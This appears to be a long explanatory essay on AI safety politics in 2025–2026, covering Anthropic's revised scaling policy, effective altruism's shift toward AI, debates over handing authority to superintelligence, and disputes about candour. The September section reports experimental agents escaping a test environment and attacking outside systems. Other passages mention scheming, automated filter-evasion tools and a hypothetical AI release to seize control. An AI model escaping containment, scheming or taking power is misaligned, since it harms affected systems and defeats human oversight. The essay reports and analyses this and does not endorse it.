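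On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. The company told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its longer explanation describes a problem that supporters of conditional pauses had underestimated in 2023, when they expected a test to show whether a model was dangerous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, because passing a test doesn't show that a model would help a real person make a weapon. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

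The higher safety levels were also out of reach. They implied protecting models from theft by the best-resourced governments, which the research organisation RAND currently considers impossible without help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought Anthropic might need years to provide that protection, and that models requiring it might arrive within two. Declaring that a model required it would then have forced the company to stop, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that none did. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he didn't want to depend on people resisting that pressure.

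Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For its own part, it publishes safety goals, grades its progress towards them and regularly reports on the risks of its models. Outside experts review some of these reports. In October 2026 Anthropic met one of its goals almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways round the company's filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

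The policy still requires a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't show that catastrophic risk is contained, or if every competitor near the frontier has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worried the people who wanted a pause. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

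Critics on LessWrong accused Anthropic of breaking its word. One, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the policy. Karnofsky answered that Anthropic had always been free to revise it. METR's original proposal had also included an escape clause for companies whose rivals refused to slow down. Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a firmer promise, and said he would have written a much less ambitious policy if he had known people would treat it as permanent.

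The critics have the stronger argument. A company that wanted to pause only if its rivals did could have said so in 2023, and people who relied on its employees' assurances had no reason to look for the exception in another organisation's blog post. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* then asked where he had expressed that disbelief beforehand. According to Mowshowitz in the same post, some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. That goes too far, since Anthropic did build its filters because of a promise. The companies have kept the promises that took a moderate amount of money and effort, but they have weakened the ones that could have made them lose the race.

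One of Karnofsky's critics thought that most of the AI safety community's talent and money had gone into designing tests and conditional promises when it should have gone into asking governments to slow AI down. A participant who had disagreed with the critic in 2023 admitted that the critic's view had held up better. Karnofsky replied that politicians had shown little appetite for conditional rules and almost none for stopping at once, so the campaign for an immediate pause had been even less successful. Both describe failures, and neither can show that the other plan would have worked with more support.

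Karnofsky also wrote in February that he did not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Nine months later, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

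## 2025: what effective altruism should prioritise if AGI is near

Effective altruists rank causes partly by how much good extra work can do, so their ranking depends on how much time is left before AGI. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put most of its new effort into helping people make the transition to AGI safe, because it thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. It would keep its existing articles on other problems online, but its new writing, podcasts and career advice would mostly be about AI.

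80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem for years. But it had also introduced EA to many people who went on to work on poverty or farmed animals, and some of them objected on the EA Forum. One, a doctor who runs health centres in rural Uganda, found it tone-deaf that the announcement said so little about the people it would hurt and alienate. Others thought an organisation that attracts readers by offering to help them do good shouldn't steer them all towards one cause, especially when experts disagree so much about when AGI will come.

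The worry about steering newcomers is more serious. Smaller advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, still help people who want to work on other causes, but many newcomers never hear of them. If AGI takes until 2050, those causes will have lost years of recruits because of a mistaken forecast. Still, an organisation that follows EA's principles and thinks one problem is far more urgent than the rest can hardly give every problem equal space.

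### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill offered a different answer that October in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's organisers. Some people who worked on AI safety had told him that EA had done its job by noticing AI about ten years before everyone else, and could now fade away. Others wanted the movement to return to global health, farmed animals and effective giving. He thought effective altruists should instead take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including the problems that would remain if somebody solved alignment. His additions include:

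- AI character: how a model should behave, and whether it should simply follow instructions or have good values of its own.
- AI welfare and rights: what people would owe to AI systems that can suffer or flourish.
- Persuasion: the use of AI to manipulate people or make it harder to tell what is true.
- AI-enabled coups: a small group using AI to seize power.
- Gradual disempowerment: people losing influence bit by bit as AI takes over more of the economy and government, without anyone seizing power.
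- Space governance: who may claim and use resources beyond Earth.

He wanted at least 30% of EA's teaching material, and perhaps half of its online debate, to cover such subjects. About 15% of effective altruists would work on them at first, rising to 30% or more. The older causes would remain, but he warned that people could use the slogan "principles-first" as an excuse for never changing the list of causes.

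MacAskill's main reason was neglectedness. Technical safety researchers now have training programmes, and at some companies a newcomer can earn around $1 million a year, including shares, but almost nobody trains people to prevent AI-enabled coups. He also thought that EA had become intellectually dull, partly because its leaders had worried too much about public relations since FTX collapsed. He expected new questions to revive it.

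By MacAskill's figures, a typical member of a university group is about 20 and needs around three years before contributing much to AI safety, so someone recruited in 2025 would start to be useful in 2028. If AGI came sooner, that recruit would be too late to help align it, but might still help with problems that continue afterwards. MacAskill therefore thought universities had probably gone too far in replacing EA groups with AI safety groups. He admitted that there was also a good argument for the switch, since student interest in AI safety was booming and an EA group might miss the chance to use it.

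The plan's practical weakness is that few organisations could employ the people it calls for. MacAskill compared the new causes to AI safety around 2014, and expected most people to take other jobs for now and be ready to switch. He also conceded that the work would achieve less if AGI was only three years away.

One reader replied that a movement can do a lot of good without new ideas, and that people who have spent years in one field shouldn't rush off to the next. MacAskill answered that the aim is to do the most good, and that movements often cling to old priorities after the facts have changed, as environmentalists did in opposing nuclear power. Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different people, because someone with ten years' experience of malaria programmes would lose much more by switching causes than a student would.

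Support within the movement had been shifting towards AI well before 2025. In Rethink Priorities' 2020 survey of about 2,000 effective altruists, global poverty was still the most popular cause, but AI had been gaining on it for several years. Funding shifted more slowly. By mid-2023, Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly 12% of its total grant spending. GiveWell, which mostly funds health programmes in poor countries, raised almost as much from other donors in 2024 alone. The total was a record $310 million, according to the reader who defended the movement's practical work.

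### Survival or a better future

The reasoning behind MacAskill's longer list of causes appears in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought, the research group where he works, published in August 2025. He and his co-authors divide the value of the future into two parts:

expected value = (chance of surviving) × (value if humanity survives)

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives would on average be worth only 10% as much as the best achievable future. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best achievable. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the risk of extinction unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. On these figures, falling short of the best achievable future is a problem 36 times as large as the risk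 of extinction.

MacAskill and his co-authors defend an estimate as low as 10% by arguing that even a peaceful, rich and free world might make one enormous moral mistake, as past societies did when they accepted slavery. It might, for instance, mistreat digital minds or leave most of outer space unused when it could have supported good lives. Moderate failures would also greatly reduce a civilisation's value if that value depends on several things multiplied together. A society that achieves 80% of what is possible on each of ten such things ends up with only 11% of the possible value.

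The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Lost through extinction | Lost by falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 20% | 10% | 8 points | 18 points |
| 5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points |

Falling short is the larger problem whenever the chance of survival is higher than the share of what matters that a surviving future is expected to achieve. Someone who thinks extinction is 80% likely can therefore accept MacAskill's claim about scale if they expect a surviving future to achieve less than 20% of what matters. Someone who expects it to achieve 90% can accept the claim only if they put the chance of survival above 90%.

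People who put survival first usually reply instead that extinction can't be undone. If humanity survives, later generations can correct its moral mistakes, and they will probably know more about how to do so. Alignment researchers can also test at least some of their methods, but nobody can watch a million years of history to check whether a new institution improved it. In MacAskill's example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 points of value, and raising the quality of the future by one percentage point adds 0.8. Work on survival is still the better choice if the same effort can raise the chance of survival by more than eight times as many points as it could raise quality, which may well be possible. MacAskill accepts that his case for the additional causes looks very weak to people who think a hostile AI takeover is highly likely.

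He responds to the point about later correction by arguing that AGI might make early mistakes permanent. Human rulers die and institutions decay, but AI systems could in principle enforce the same rules indefinitely. If so, a world that solved alignment and then rushed into AGI could be stuck with the values of whoever was in charge. People who expect alignment to go well therefore have another reason to want a slower pace, although the extra time would help only if they used it to settle political and moral questions as well as technical ones.

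### Who the future is for

Most of the value in these calculations could belong to nonhuman minds. Effective altruists have used their principle of impartiality to argue for helping strangers abroad and caged chickens. If AI systems can feel pleasure and pain, the principle applies to them too, and they could far outnumber people.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pursued this idea at length in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which considers "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get much more well-being out of the same resources than a person does. Such a mind might run on little energy, think quickly, feel pleasures more intense than any human's, and be easy to copy. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would then seem to have to give the machines everything. Philosophers have long used a similar imaginary creature, the "utility monster", to argue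 against utilitarianism.

Shulman and Bostrom considered a compromise in which super-beneficiaries would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider the result almost perfect, and humans might be nearly as content as if they had kept everything, because advanced AI could create so much wealth. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred times as large as today's entire economy. But humans would need some way to make sure that the owners of the other 99.99% continued to respect the arrangement.

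Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people who reason like this should not be in charge of building AI. His essay *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, attacks total utilitarianism, which he says utilitarians in frontier AI development mostly favour. Hendrycks organised the 2023 statement on extinction, so the attack came from inside the existential-risk community.

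He argues that the compromise reveals what its supporters would do if they couldn't have both. He also objects to the field's vocabulary. Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI. If humanity died out and happy machines filled the galaxy, that would be a catastrophe for humans, but it would hardly count as existential under this definition. Hendrycks says that the Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used a separate term, "hx-risk", for threats to humans.

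Hendrycks imagines that voters decide to limit AI's power and keep humans in control of society. A utilitarian employee at an AI company might think this locks in a bad future, and release an AI able to take control because it would supposedly make better decisions. The employee might accept some risk of human extinction to do this, though Hendrycks doesn't claim that utilitarians at AI companies want people to die.

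As evidence that such people exist, Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and another 5% because they expect it to be fitter to survive. These are one person's guesses about the whole profession, so they are weak evidence about effective altruists in particular. Hendrycks also quotes the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who wants to hand control to AIs that reflect on philosophy because he thinks they are more likely than humans to get important moral questions right.

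Hendrycks's scenario is less natural for a utilitarian than he suggests, although he is right that impartiality offers no basic reason to prefer humans. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, and if they don't, a galaxy full of them is worth nothing to a utilitarian. Bostrom's 2003 calculation also implies that waiting loses almost no value compared with making an irreversible mistake. A utilitarian should therefore be willing to leave humans in charge for a century or more while scientists investigate. The danger comes from someone who is sure the machines are conscious and also believes that a decision to keep humans in charge would be permanent.

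He proposes an alternative, "Eigenism", on which people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. A parent may favour their own child, and humanity may favour itself, while still showing some compassion to strangers and machines. Many people would find this closer to their own morality. However, people often feel most connected to those who share their nationality, race or sex, so an Eigenist needs some way to rule out prejudice. Some effective altruists replied that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute impartiality, since slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

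Hendrycks wants the US government to block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies once machines can do more of the research. He doesn't explain how officials would identify them, and a government that vetted engineers for their moral philosophy would create its own dangers. One EA Forum post, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, nevertheless called his essay much better informed than most criticism of the movement and warned effective altruists that they needed an answer to it.

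Concern for AI welfare can be a reason to slow development, because a company that can't tell whether its models suffer might create billions of miserable minds before anyone finds out. Someone who is impartial between humans and AIs and someone who cares only about humans could therefore support the same pause but disagree about what should happen when it ends.

### The November 2026 dispute over handover

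By November 2026 the question had moved from philosophy papers to newspapers, usually under the name "handover". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) described a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent superintelligence to end up ruling everyone. The employee didn't prefer that outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier and found such opinions common there.

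She also discussed an essay by Scott Alexander, who wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asked how anyone could be sure the AI was benevolent, and when the rest of humanity would get to consent. Alexander's condition assumes that the first problem has been solved. The problem of consent would remain even if the AI were perfectly benevolent, unless people had chosen the arrangement and could reverse it.

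Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October attacking what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will sideline humans. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said he despised this view, and that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He pointed out that if someone who held the view five or ten years ago had been told what today's AI could do, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. But he admitted that he could be wrong, and that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might not survive. He published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), noting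 that the views were his own.

Ball's distinction between expecting a handover and wanting one matters when estimating how many people support it. Teslo's source would count as a supporter if asked what a realistic good outcome looks like, but as an opponent if asked what he hoped for.

A week later, the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with internal discussions at Anthropic, who said some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. A slide from several years earlier, which became public during a lawsuit, described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by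 god in a box".

Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to hand decisions to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

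Amodei replied the same day in a long post, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. He accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that carries out a whole task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

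The distinction is sound, and it covers most of the quotations that Mills collected. A person can let a machine steer a car without letting it decide where everyone should live. The distinction is harder to apply to the economy in Amodei's 2024 essay, because an AI that decides who gets what exercises one of the main powers of a government, though he offered the idea only as a possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his previous remarks on the subject. Mills does not say how many employees hold the view, and most of the evidence about them in the report comes from unnamed people.

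Anthropic's competitors had already taken the opposite side in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei said that rivals were repeating slogans about human control without making different products. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) treated this remark as a counter-attack. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei had a point, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. But the same criticism applies to Anthropic, which also promises democratic control and has not explained how voters would control a machine they couldn't understand.

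Unlike Connor Williams, Zvi Mowshowitz believed Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he called the Axios framing uncharitable at best and wrote that the denial matched everything he knew of Amodei's public record. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, also rejected Ball's "silent consensus".

But Mowshowitz was no happier with the companies' position. He thought most of their leaders knew that people didn't want a handover, had no better idea, and were hoping that a democratic solution would emerge, perhaps with the AIs' help. He found each alternative that others had suggested either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. The only exception he knew of was not building superintelligence.

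Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, has proposed one of those alternatives. He wants developers to use AI to monitor other AI, and to keep aligned systems far enough ahead that they can contain any misaligned ones. He accepts that people will quickly lose control on the present path. According to Mowshowitz, even this plan would require limiting the speed of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to do that.

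## April 2026: the dispute over candour and political caution

In April 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone argued about whether effective altruists had said so plainly enough. The dispute began when Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, said there was only about a 55% chance that EA's overall effect on AI risk had been good. When someone asked what effective altruists had done wrong, he posted his answer on X, and the dispute spread to LessWrong.

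### Bensinger's charges

Bensinger objected to the way effective altruists talked, as well as to the money and staff they had supplied to AI companies. He thought they planned how to spin their statements instead of simply saying what they believed, and he accused them of appealing to modesty when it suited them. "Modest epistemology" is its critics' name for distrusting one's own arguments when they go beyond accepted opinion. Someone who also insists on hard data can use it to dismiss most warnings about superintelligence, since nobody can collect data on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

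Bensinger mainly criticised "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people". He said they expected AI to become vastly superhuman soon but thought a good scientist shouldn't speculate about the new dangers. They wanted worried people to play down their concerns, gain influence and use it later. According to Bensinger, they also put the burden of proof on people who wanted to stop, who were expected to prove that alignment couldn't work and that governments could reach an international agreement. He pointed out that in engineering, the builder has to show that a design is safe.

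He thought ordinary scientists would probably have been more frank, because they are often bad at political games and dislike them. He also thought the public can follow a debate if specialists blurt out what they think, or have a simple motive such as making money, but not if they shade the truth for complicated reasons.

Bensinger had made part of this complaint in 2021, in reply to Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger said that effective altruists tended to publish low numbers. In 2016, for instance, Karnofsky had given transformative AI "at least" a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which told readers his minimum but not his best guess. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe at 1% to 10%, although Bensinger believed that at least 80% of safety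 researchers at five leading organisations would have said more than 10%. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, doubted this and offered to bet on it. Carlsmith answered that inflating a risk out of caution is also a mistake. A year later he raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered that the people Bensinger had in mind had stated the danger in public. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky called the situation "terrifying" and said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI development and demand a strong case for safety before going on. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei had also said he wished there were five to ten more years before AGI. He thought an agreement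 with China would be very hard to enforce, but was confident that he and Demis Hassabis could work something out if China couldn't buy the chips.

Alexander thought Bensinger was mistaking disagreement for evasion. Karnofsky and Amodei don't tell people that every strategy except a pause is hopeless, because they don't believe it.

He also argued that careless candour can backfire. His example was MIRI, which had helped DeepMind find investors and had drawn Altman and Musk towards AI. It had told rich people that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and would then destroy the world, and he thought they had paid less attention to the second part. Bensinger replied that MIRI had spent some 20 years trying hard not to speed AI up, and that any speed-up it had caused was small.

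### Allies as a portfolio

Alexander also complained about attacks on allies. He thought every available plan would probably fail, so it was sensible to try many and hope that one worked. In theory, he supported the campaign for a pause, but he feared that MIRI and PauseAI would use any help he gave them to attack other safety advocates while Altman went on building AGI.

If two strategies succeed or fail independently, with chances a and b, then

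chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Some invented figures show what is at stake:

| Situation | Pause campaign | Safety work in companies | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks the other | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Campaigners drive away safety staff | 12% | 5% | 16.4% |
| Campaigners win many supporters | 15% | 8% | 21.8% |
| Companies talk down a treaty | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

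Criticism of allies can therefore raise or lower the total, and nobody in the dispute had evidence about which it does. The last row is close to Bensinger's own answer. In an essay that January, Amodei had warned that pessimism about alignment could be self-fulfilling, but had dismissed coordinating with China. Bensinger thought pessimism about coordination was much more likely to be self-fulfilling. He also asked how his posts were supposed to have obstructed Anthropic's work. If Alexander's rule forbids undermining other people's strategies, it applies to Amodei as much as to MIRI.

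One reader doubted that a portfolio is safe, arguing that companies may hold back a model until they have fixed its obvious faults, so a researcher who fixes those faults may hasten the release of a model that still has hidden ones. Another replied that companies probably won't delay releases until scheming (a model concealing its aims from its developers) is solved, so solving it would still be a clear gain.

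A third reader compared the quarrel to a game in which two players each claim a share of a pie and get nothing if the claims add up to more than 100%. An even split is stable, but so is 65 to 35. If the players have no agreed way to measure the shares, each can sincerely believe that they are cooperating and the other is being greedy.

### Shlegeris and Habryka

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought both men were wrong about what people believed. He said Bensinger had confused Amodei with the people who used to work on AI at Open Philanthropy, such as Karnofsky, Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Those people had tried for years to think through the dangers of superintelligence, and he had never felt pressure from them to play down his concerns. He thought parts of the description, including the charge about the burden of proof, were fairer when applied to Anthropic. But he thought Amodei was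 reasonably honest about misalignment and simply put the chance of a catastrophe from it below 5%, a view Shlegeris considered very bad.

Shlegeris had corrected Bensinger on a similar point before. After MacAskill reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bensinger thought he was largely content with how AI companies were behaving, although MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important". Shlegeris said that MIRI's staff often hear "this will probably be fine because of Y" as a claim that Y guarantees a good outcome.

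He criticised Alexander nearly as harshly. He argued that Amodei struggles to convince people because the danger sounds implausible, and that most of Amodei's audience has never heard of MIRI. He also said that MIRI's staff criticised others because they sincerely, if perhaps foolishly, thought the other strategies were bad, not to force anyone into MIRI's own strategy.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, agreed that Bensinger had caricatured his opponents but thought the caricature was reasonably accurate about Anthropic's leaders. He guessed it also fitted the heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. By his count, about 55% of the safety talent in EA works at Anthropic, so he saw little point in treating the company and the movement as separate.

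Habryka also said that Coefficient Giving had cut off funding for people whose public statements were less strategic than Moskovitz wanted. Shlegeris was sorry that Lightcone had lost its grant but thought Habryka's claim was a poor summary of the funder's decisions. Habryka has first-hand knowledge of the dispute but also a grievance. His best argument, which needs no inside knowledge, is that the post in which Alexander denied that effective altruists were shy about their beliefs also blamed MIRI for not being careful enough about what it said.

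### What Bensinger and Alexander withdrew

Bensinger called his first post "sloppy". He apologised for seeming to criticise all of Open Philanthropy's past and present staff, and accepted that many of them had reasonable views. He also admitted confusing readers by mixing sarcasm into his summaries of others' beliefs. He had written that governments are quick to ban things, but conceded that this doesn't make a ban on superintelligence easy. He now described EA's overall effect on AI risk as probably positive but very uncertain. He still thought Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI had been a disaster and that Anthropic's public messages were irresponsible.

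Alexander withdrew and apologised for his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had assumed that MIRI's communications staff were speaking for the institute when they posted on X. He narrowed his complaint to PauseAI, Bensinger and, less certainly, Yudkowsky. He also broadly accepted that Amodei doesn't consider an AI takeover very plausible, though he thought Amodei saw a high risk of something like permanent dictatorship. He still regarded Amodei as a possible ally and thought it would be foolish to alienate him.

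The positions in dispute were these:

| Group | Whose account | P(doom) | Coordination | Public speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaders | Their own | Amodei, 2025: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Amodei: a deal with China would be very hard to enforce | Amodei, 2026: wants to "jolt people awake" |
| Anthropic's leaders | Others' | Shlegeris: Amodei puts catastrophic misalignment below 5% | Bensinger: they assume it will fail and make it harder | Bensinger: mostly reassuring. Shlegeris: reasonably honest |
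| Open Philanthropy's former AI staff | Their own | Karnofsky, 2023: 10% to 90%. Carlsmith, 2022: over 10% by 2070 | Karnofsky, 2025: would probably pause if everyone agreed, but many companies don't want to slow down | Karnofsky, 2025: "I kind of won't shut up about it" |
| Open Philanthropy's former AI staff | Others' | Alexander: Karnofsky says 50%. Shlegeris: generally higher than Amodei | Shlegeris: they don't assume that governments can't coordinate | Shlegeris: franker than many effective altruists. Habryka: some were once more guarded |
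| MIRI | Its staff's own | Yudkowsky, 2023: everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under present conditions | Bensinger, 2026: a ban is "hard but maybe doable" | Bensinger, 2026: experts should say what they think |
| MIRI | Others' | Alexander, 2023: Yudkowsky is above 90% | Habryka: wants the means to stop for many years, not a short pause | Shlegeris: open about the risk, but unpersuasive |

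### Which charges anyone can check

The general claim that these people hid their fears is false. Karnofsky had given his range of 10% to 90% in *We're Not Ready*, two years before the interview that Alexander quoted. Alexander was slightly careless about the 50%, though, since he had noted in 2023 that the figure was an answer to only "a somewhat related question".

Bensinger made a better version of the charge. He said Anthropic should be judged by the impression its average statement gives, with prominent statements counting for more, rather than by whether someone could find an alarming quotation. He pointed out that Amodei gave his 25% figure only when an interviewer asked for it, and that few people outside the field would know what "really, really badly" meant.

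He was right about the wording. Axios defined p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". If Shlegeris is right about Amodei's views, less than five of the 25 percentage points come from misalignment, and the rest must come from other disasters, such as a dictatorship, that many people might survive. Readers could therefore take the figure for a much higher estimate of extinction than Amodei intended. The vague wording exaggerated the danger in this case, although Bensinger had complained that Anthropic usually played it down.

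He went too far in claiming that Amodei had never tried to draw attention to such warnings. Amodei gave Axios his 38-page essay before publication, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it on 26 January as a warning to the world about "civilization-level damage". But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the essay implied that Anthropic could handle the danger if it had a small lead. Greenblatt also wanted Amodei to separate what a sensible government would do from what Amodei thought was politically possible. Making that distinction is a useful test of candour, because readers who see only the feasible proposal may assume that the writer thinks it is enough.

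Nobody in the dispute measured how much danger Anthropic's public statements conveyed on average. Someone could sample its posts, interviews and testimony, weight each item by audience size, and ask ordinary readers how much danger they inferred. Bensinger's examples include Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate, which referred to the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" although he expected very powerful AI within years. The testimony was misleading, but a few chosen examples can't establish what Anthropic's statements conveyed on average.

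Public evidence supports half of the charge about the burden of proof. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though its tests could no longer show that the risk was low. A rule that put the burden on the builder would have required the company to stop. The other half is weaker, because Amodei gives reasons to doubt that a treaty would work rather than simply demanding proof that it would. But he does make a treaty sound less likely. According to Axios (2025), he said that allowing chip sales to China might be "the single most disastrous national security decision" of the presidential term. A government that accepts this will probably find it harder to treat China as a partner.

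The charge that influential people pressed others to keep quiet rests on private impressions. Habryka felt such pressure and Shlegeris never did, and both may be right about their own experience. Habryka also remembered Cotra making remarks like those Bensinger had mocked, but another commenter thought he was misremembering. Habryka was about 75% sure that she had put the remarks in writing, but he didn't produce them. Shlegeris's figure for Amodei is also an impression, although Alexander broadly shared it.

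A reader who briefs European officials on AI thought the argument about wording was secondary. The reader estimated that about 88% of the policymakers they dealt with had never discussed the danger with anyone, and another 10% had mostly heard people dismiss it.

Events in September support that view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that prominent people had been giving similar odds for years, yet millions of readers were shocked. Hubinger had spoken as plainly as Bensinger wants, but many people took his statement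 for a blunder or a marketing trick.

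## September 2026: company leaders call for a slower pace

Coxon and Hubinger reached so many people partly because of events that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Anthropic also announced that its models had got into real systems during tests. The two announcements came about a week apart, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

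AI development was also getting faster, largely because AI was doing more of it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes three stages of this shift. In the first, people design the experiments and write the code with help from AI. In the second, where he thinks the industry is now, AI does most of that work while people supervise. The last is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs, trains and tests its own successor without human involvement.

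METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. The estimate covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, so progress may have been slower in work that needs more judgement.

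### The staff letter and Coxon's resignation

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. *Pacing the Frontier* said that companies and countries were under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing the whole industry at once. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

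The signatories wanted society to have the option of slowing down, so even someone who thought the present pace was fine could sign. Many people nevertheless took this as a call to slow down, as the headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) shows. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

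AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" more precisely as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. The group had previously published a plan in which countries reach an agreement before they seriously regulate AI at home, but it now thought that starting with American rules might be more realistic.

Coxon resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not accuse either of faking it. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.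 He did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

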